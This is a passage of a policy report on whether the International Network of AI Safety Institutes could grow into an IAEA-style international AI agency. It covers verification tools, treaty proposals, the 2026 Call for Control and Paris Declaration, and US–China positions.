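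Brundage, writing during the bombing of Iran, drew a similar lesson. The IAEA had access to much of the country's nuclear programme, and hardly anyone doubted its main findings. Yet the US and Israel still seemed to disagree about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, and inspections did not prevent the war. Brundage supports an IAEA for AI but does not expect it to settle such conflicts.

These cases are good evidence against expecting too much of inspectors, but weak evidence for preferring the Network, which can neither find violations nor punish them. In Iran and Syria, inspectors gave other governments facts to act on, and most of the failures came later, when powerful states disagreed about what to do.

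The wider literature offers more support for comparing AI governance with the IAEA than for creating an IAEA for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works and found that most of those on an IAEA for AI stressed the model's limits, and many argued against copying any single existing body. Hatz still concluded that the analogy is useful even where the technologies differ, because it gives researchers ready-made concepts, helps them learn from policies that failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

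One reason to discount that conclusion a little is that Hatz included only works that set out to draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and that made recommendations. Their authors presumably thought the comparison worth making before they began. An analogy can also be a good source of ideas without being a fair test of an existing organisation.

### Which IAEA tools would carry over

Examining the IAEA's methods one by one is more informative than arguing about the agency as a whole. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) assesses 24 tools the agency uses to evaluate states. Many depend on measuring nuclear material. Krawec discusses three in detail, two of which need no such measurements, and rates them by how feasible an AI version would be.

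A database of public information gets the highest rating. The IAEA's database collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, and analysts check the entries for the countries they cover. An AI version could track model releases, patents and chip shipments. Independent researchers could build it because it would need nobody's consent, and the Network could build it without new powers.

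Krawec gives voluntary reporting a medium rating. States sometimes tell the IAEA more than their agreements require, and AI companies already publish documents about their models' abilities and risks. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* goes further, covering how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to embed outside evaluators in the company.

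The weakness is that the company decides what others may learn. Anthropic gave the research group METR a great deal of access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers, which is a reasonable concern. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that redactions had affected the evidence, but readers cannot check most of the reasoning.

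Krawec gives inventory lists the lowest rating. The IAEA requires a plant to count and measure all its nuclear material, and a data centre could similarly list its chips, servers and memory. Krawec rates the idea low because it would need a central body with the power to demand the lists, which is a bigger obstacle than counting chips.

The IAEA tools that are easiest to borrow are those that depend least on its legal powers, but they would be less useful without those powers. Krawec attributes much of the IAEA's success to comparing what states report with what inspectors find and what other sources reveal. Without inspectors, an AI body would often be comparing a company's private reports with its public announcements.

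### A network instead of an overseer

Some writers think a single agency is the wrong aim. In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, Komaitis (2026) responds to a call by the leaders of more than 30 countries for stronger controls on frontier AI. Komaitis supports mandatory testing but doubts the need for a new central institution. The paper's model is the internet, which no single body runs. One organisation writes technical standards, regional registries hand out addresses, and another body coordinates domain names.

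Internet security developed in much the same way. After the Morris worm disrupted large parts of the internet in 1988, countries and companies set up their own response teams, and from 1990 they shared what they learned through a forum called FIRST. Komaitis wants AI institutes to follow this pattern, with common standards, accreditation and controlled access to models. An evaluator in Nairobi might notice a problem with language or public services that one in Silicon Valley would miss. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, also describes the institutes as trusted nodes in an international network.

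By this standard the Network looks much better. Komaitis wants a test in London to be comparable with one in Nairobi, and the joint exercises showed how much work that takes. A network can also act sooner than a treaty body. Just Security's contributors argue for a rapid response network among the existing institutes because the world cannot wait a decade for countries to ratify a treaty.

An internet provider has a strong reason to follow the common standards because ignoring them cuts it off from everyone else, but an AI company that hides a bad test result loses nothing unless someone finds out. A single company's refusal to take part is also more serious in AI, which Komaitis acknowledges is far more concentrated than the internet.

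National law could deal with an unwilling company, and other Network members could give their institutes powers like those of the EU's AI Office without creating an agency. The US has not done this. In September 2026, AI executives signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House that leaves audits to the companies' own boards. Görgen (2026) writes in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that the commitment gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions.

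An unwilling government is a harder problem, because no institute can inspect another country's laboratories uninvited. A treaty could give inspectors that access, but only if the government had signed it. A copy of the nuclear system would be weakest in the US and China, the leading AI powers, because they are among the five states that choose which of their nuclear facilities to open to the IAEA. An AI agency would need more access to both countries than the IAEA has ever had.

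## Could the Network grow into an international agency?

The Network could become an agency only if governments signed a treaty creating one, and its members have shown little sign of wanting that. In late 2026 some of them asked the UN to explore a new AI institution, but did not suggest that the Network should become that institution. The Network could more plausibly grow by doing technical work for a new agency.

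### Belfield's five phases

In Belfield's five-phase plan, the Network is an early stage of an International AI Agency, which would set standards, monitor compliance and help countries share the benefits of AI.

| Phase | What it involves | Progress by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. First evaluations | Institutes test the GPT-5 generation of models | Done by some institutes, with the companies' permission |
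| 2. The Network | Members share information, test together and divide up research | Three joint tests and shared guidance, but no public system for exchanging confidential data |
| 3. Safeguards | Governments use AI summits to agree on standards and on dangerous levels of capability | Voluntary commitments, but no agreed danger levels |
| 4. Monitoring | Outsiders compare companies' conduct with their promises and try out remote checks on chips | The EU has begun enforcing its own law, but no international body monitors companies |
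| 5. Inspections | Inspectors carry out trial audits of the largest data centres | Not begun |

The plan has mostly stalled at the third phase. At Seoul in 2024, governments said they would work out the threshold at which a model's risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready for the Paris summit in February 2025. Until they agree on that threshold, a monitoring body could check little beyond whether companies keep their own promises.

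Belfield expected inspections to take a long time to set up, since the IAEA's model agreement for inspecting whole countries came thirteen years after its founding. To protect trade secrets, inspectors might check only randomly chosen racks of chips for tampering with the monitoring equipment. American drug companies were also worried about trade secrets in the 1990s, when they lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention.

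Countries would also need a reason to let inspectors in. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which countries that make advanced chips would sell them in large quantities only to countries that met the agency's standards. The NPT restricts nuclear exports in a similar way. The main suppliers of chips and chip-making equipment are in the US, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so a few Network members would hold much of the bargaining power.

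This is the most useful part of the plan, because it offers countries something in return for inspections. But it would put little pressure on the US, which is one of the suppliers. It would also reward developers for learning to train good models with fewer chips. Belfield acknowledges this risk, and Anthropic's recent figures suggest that developers are already learning to do so.

### A treaty with the power to pause

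*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes giving the institutes far more power. Under its Conditional AI Safety Treaty, developers who used more than a set amount of training compute would have to accept audits of their models, information security and risk management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

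The threshold would determine how much work the institutes had. Scholefield and colleagues review earlier proposals that range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. One Nvidia H100 chip could perform 10²¹ operations in about a month, while 10²⁵ would take about 2,900 of them 100 days. The lower threshold would cover small companies and university groups, far more than the existing institutes could audit. The higher one would miss a growing number of dangerous models as algorithms improved.

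The institutes would also have to decide when a risk was unacceptable. The UK's institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Evaluations are also not very good at proving that a system is dangerous. A model may pass a biology test and still be of little use to a beginner trying to make a weapon, though a model that fails probably can't help someone make one.

Scholefield and colleagues describe two responses to this. Righetti wants tests realistic enough to persuade policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to show that their models are safe. With today's tests, an institute would probably order very few pauses if it had to prove danger, but it might order them constantly if developers had to prove safety. A treaty would have to specify who has the burden of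 proof before anyone could predict its effects.

Most governments would also have to change their laws to let their institutes stop a company. If each institute audited its own country's companies, the other members would have to trust it to be strict. The IAEA largely avoids this problem by employing its own inspectors.

### A secretariat and tiers of membership

A more modest plan came from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, shortly before the Network's first meeting. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, wanted to turn what they saw as a gathering of separate bodies into an organisation, with three tiers of membership:

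- Core members would be countries with established institutes. They would vote, lead working groups and have access to everything the Network shares.
- Associate members would be countries whose work on AI safety was just starting. They would join working groups and see some of the shared material, but would not vote.
- Observers could include other governments, international organisations, universities and AI companies. They would advise on particular projects.

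A small secretariat would run the Network. The countries with the most developed institutes, probably the UK and the US, would hold permanent positions in it, and one to three other core members would take turns in the rest. Joint funding would pay for the secretariat and help poorer members take part in working groups.

None of this needs a treaty, and it would fix some weaknesses. The Network now depends on whichever members are willing to lead a project. A secretariat could keep work going when one of them lost interest, though it would not give anyone access to a model. So far the members have created neither a secretariat nor a common fund. The plan also relied heavily on the US, which then skipped the third joint exercise.

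### Did the IAEA also begin small?

Supporters of gradual growth point out that the IAEA started with modest powers too. Belfield notes that its first safeguards guidelines covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

The comparison leaves out the IAEA's Statute, which provided for safeguards and inspectors from the start. The IAEA's reach grew as more governments signed agreements, but joint testing does not by itself give the Network's members any right to inspect, however long it continues.

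The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a better precedent for the gradualists. The G7 countries set it up in 1989, without a treaty, to fight money laundering. It assesses how well countries control their banks and publishes lists of those that do badly. Banks elsewhere then treat business with those countries as riskier, so governments have a strong reason to improve.

Belfield describes a proposal by Trager and colleagues for an International AI Organisation that borrows from the FATF and from the UN agencies for aviation and shipping. The organisation would mostly certify countries' regulation and leave the inspection of companies to national governments. If they all agreed, the Network's members could start assessing one another this way without a treaty. But a bad assessment would matter only if the country lost something as a result, such as its supply of advanced chips. Most members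 would also need to pass stronger laws first, because they have little regulation of frontier models to assess.

### The Call for Control

Norway and Finland launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) at the UN on 21 September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face break-in. The signatories want mandatory testing of companies' models before release, with enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks. They want governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability levels.

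The signatories chose cautious words. An institution could "enable" verification by writing methods for others to use, without employing any inspectors. The signatories want UN members to build on "existing international mechanisms" but do not name the Network as one.

Leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed at the launch. Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) reported 26 countries by 25 September, and Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026) reported about 30 on 2 November.

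Network members Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the European Commission signed at the launch, and France joined two days later. Japan and South Korea were not among the first signatories, and the UK and the US had still not signed by 25 September. Perspektif points out that the Commission president's signature does not commit each EU country.

Norwegian experts were unimpressed by the Call. Professor Morten Goodwin told the broadcaster NRK that it had no real power (Eriksen, 2026, *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*). That is true, but international agencies often begin with such an appeal. President Eisenhower's 1953 speech to the UN proposing an atomic energy agency had no legal force either, and governments agreed on the IAEA's Statute three years later. It is more worrying that neither of the two main AI powers has backed the Call, whereas Eisenhower led one of the two main nuclear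 powers.

Norway plans to make frontier AI safety its priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, and to follow up the Call there, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Norway is one of the governments pushing hardest for a new institution, but it does not belong to the Network.

### The Paris Declaration

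Seven weeks later, on 9 November, nine national leaders and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch government, 2026). The French presidency published the same text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). Four of the countries belong to the Network: Canada, France, Japan and the UK. Canada and France had also signed the earlier text. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but not Google or Meta.

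The signatories mention the Network by its new name and recognise that it can help make evaluation methods and results "more comparable and accessible" across regions, which is close to what it already does. They offer it no money, staff or authority. They call verification urgent but make no body responsible for it, and they do not repeat the Call's request for an institution.

Some of the other promises could still help the Network. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public collection of them. The Network would be well placed to run that collection. They also agreed to share information about serious incidents and to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help.

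The companies promised to build shutdown mechanisms into their models, including for training and internal use. That would cover unreleased prototypes like the one in the Hugging Face break-in. Their promise to support independent evaluation is weaker, since it applies only where appropriate and in line with "existing practices". The declaration sets no penalty for a company that breaks these promises. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French AI safety group CeSIA thought the text was too weak.

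### The United States, China and the G20

The US government opposes robust regulation of AI, prefers voluntary commitments by companies, and did not sign the Paris Declaration. Since many leading developers are American, an international agency that the US did not join would have no right to inspect much of the work that worries the agency's supporters.

China has never belonged to the Network, though it signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks alongside the US in 2023. It backs a separate World AI Cooperation Organization, which it proposed in July 2025 with headquarters in Shanghai. If that body and a Western-led agency both set standards, developers might face two sets of rules, and neither side could check the other.

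Adan and colleagues suggest working around China's absence by letting Chinese universities, technical organisations or prominent individuals join the Network as associates or observers. This could spread good testing methods, but it would not commit the Chinese government to anything. Belfield thought an agency of US allies was more likely than one that included China, because of general hostility, Chinese anger at American chip controls and American fears of spying. Such an agency could police its own members, but it could not assure them that China was keeping to the same limits, and many supporters of an IAEA for AI want one mainly for that assurance.

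The US has also proposed to China that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. Rivals would have to concede much less under an alert system than under inspections, because each government decides what to report. The system could still be valuable in a crisis, and the two countries could run it without the Network.

The UK may try to bring the two sides together. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the UK's coming G20 presidency (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The G20 is a sensible place to try, since it includes the US, China and all the Network's members except Kenya and Singapore. But it works by consensus, so the US or China could block an agreement, and it cannot give anyone a legal right to inspect.

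The UK is also working with Norway. In the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), signed on 12 November, the two governments agreed to explore ways to share advice on testing and make their international initiatives support each other. The statement is not binding, but it connects the UK, which coordinates the Network, with Norway, which wants a new institution.

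### The problem of sharing results

Even friendly governments have reasons not to share test results. Adan and colleagues point out that a company may refuse to let an institute test its model if it expects nine other governments to see the results. A technique for getting the best performance out of a model could help a competitor. Tests of whether a model can assist a cyberattack can also involve national secrets.

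They list some things that institutes can share at little risk: how they set themselves up, which models they think need testing, their testing software and their definitions of an incident. Most of what the Network has published is of this kind. Members would learn more about the danger of a new model from the riskier material, especially if their own institutes have no access to the model.

One solution is to share the most sensitive methods only among governments that already exchange intelligence. Four of the Network's ten members (Australia, Canada, the UK and the US) do so through the Five Eyes alliance. This arrangement would be practical, but the other six members would have to trust what those four told them.

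Adan and colleagues also suggest secure channels like those financial investigators use, and perhaps a central office to handle the information. An agency could go further and employ its own staff under a duty of secrecy, as the IAEA does. It could then tell every member whether a model had passed a test without revealing the test itself. Members would have to accept some conclusions they could not check, and companies would have to trust the agency's computer security.

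### Three possible outcomes

The Network could become an international agency, do technical work for a new one, or remain a forum. The three options would require very different things from governments.

| | The Network becomes the agency | It serves a new agency | It stays a forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | A founding treaty, inspection agreements and changes to national law | The same for the agency, plus an agreement on the Network's tasks | Nothing new |
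| Membership | The US at least, and China if the aim is to restrain their rivalry | The same for the agency, while the Network can stay small | Any country with a capable institute |
| Money | A common budget for inspectors, laboratories and secure computers | An agency budget that also pays institutes for their work | Each member pays for its own work, perhaps with a small shared fund |
| Access | A right to test unreleased models and enter data centres | The agency holds these rights and gives institutes what they need for a test | Companies' permission, or a member's own national law |

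Turning the Network into an international agency would keep its experienced testers together but would have few other advantages. Governments would have to negotiate almost everything from the beginning, including who could vote and who could order an inspection. Countries outside the Network might object to joining an agency that its ten members had designed.

Serving a new agency fits the Network's abilities better. The IAEA already uses national laboratories this way for nuclear samples. It sends some of its inspectors' swabs to approved laboratories without telling them which country the swabs came from. An AI agency could similarly ask two or three institutes to test the same model separately and compare their results. The joint exercises have given the institutes practice at this. But this route needs the same treaty and access rights as the first, so it faces the same political obstacles.

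The Network will probably stay a forum for the next few years, since that requires no new agreement. A secretariat, a shared fund, secure channels and stronger national laws would still make it more useful. If the US and China later accepted inspections, a new agency could draw on tested methods and trained people.
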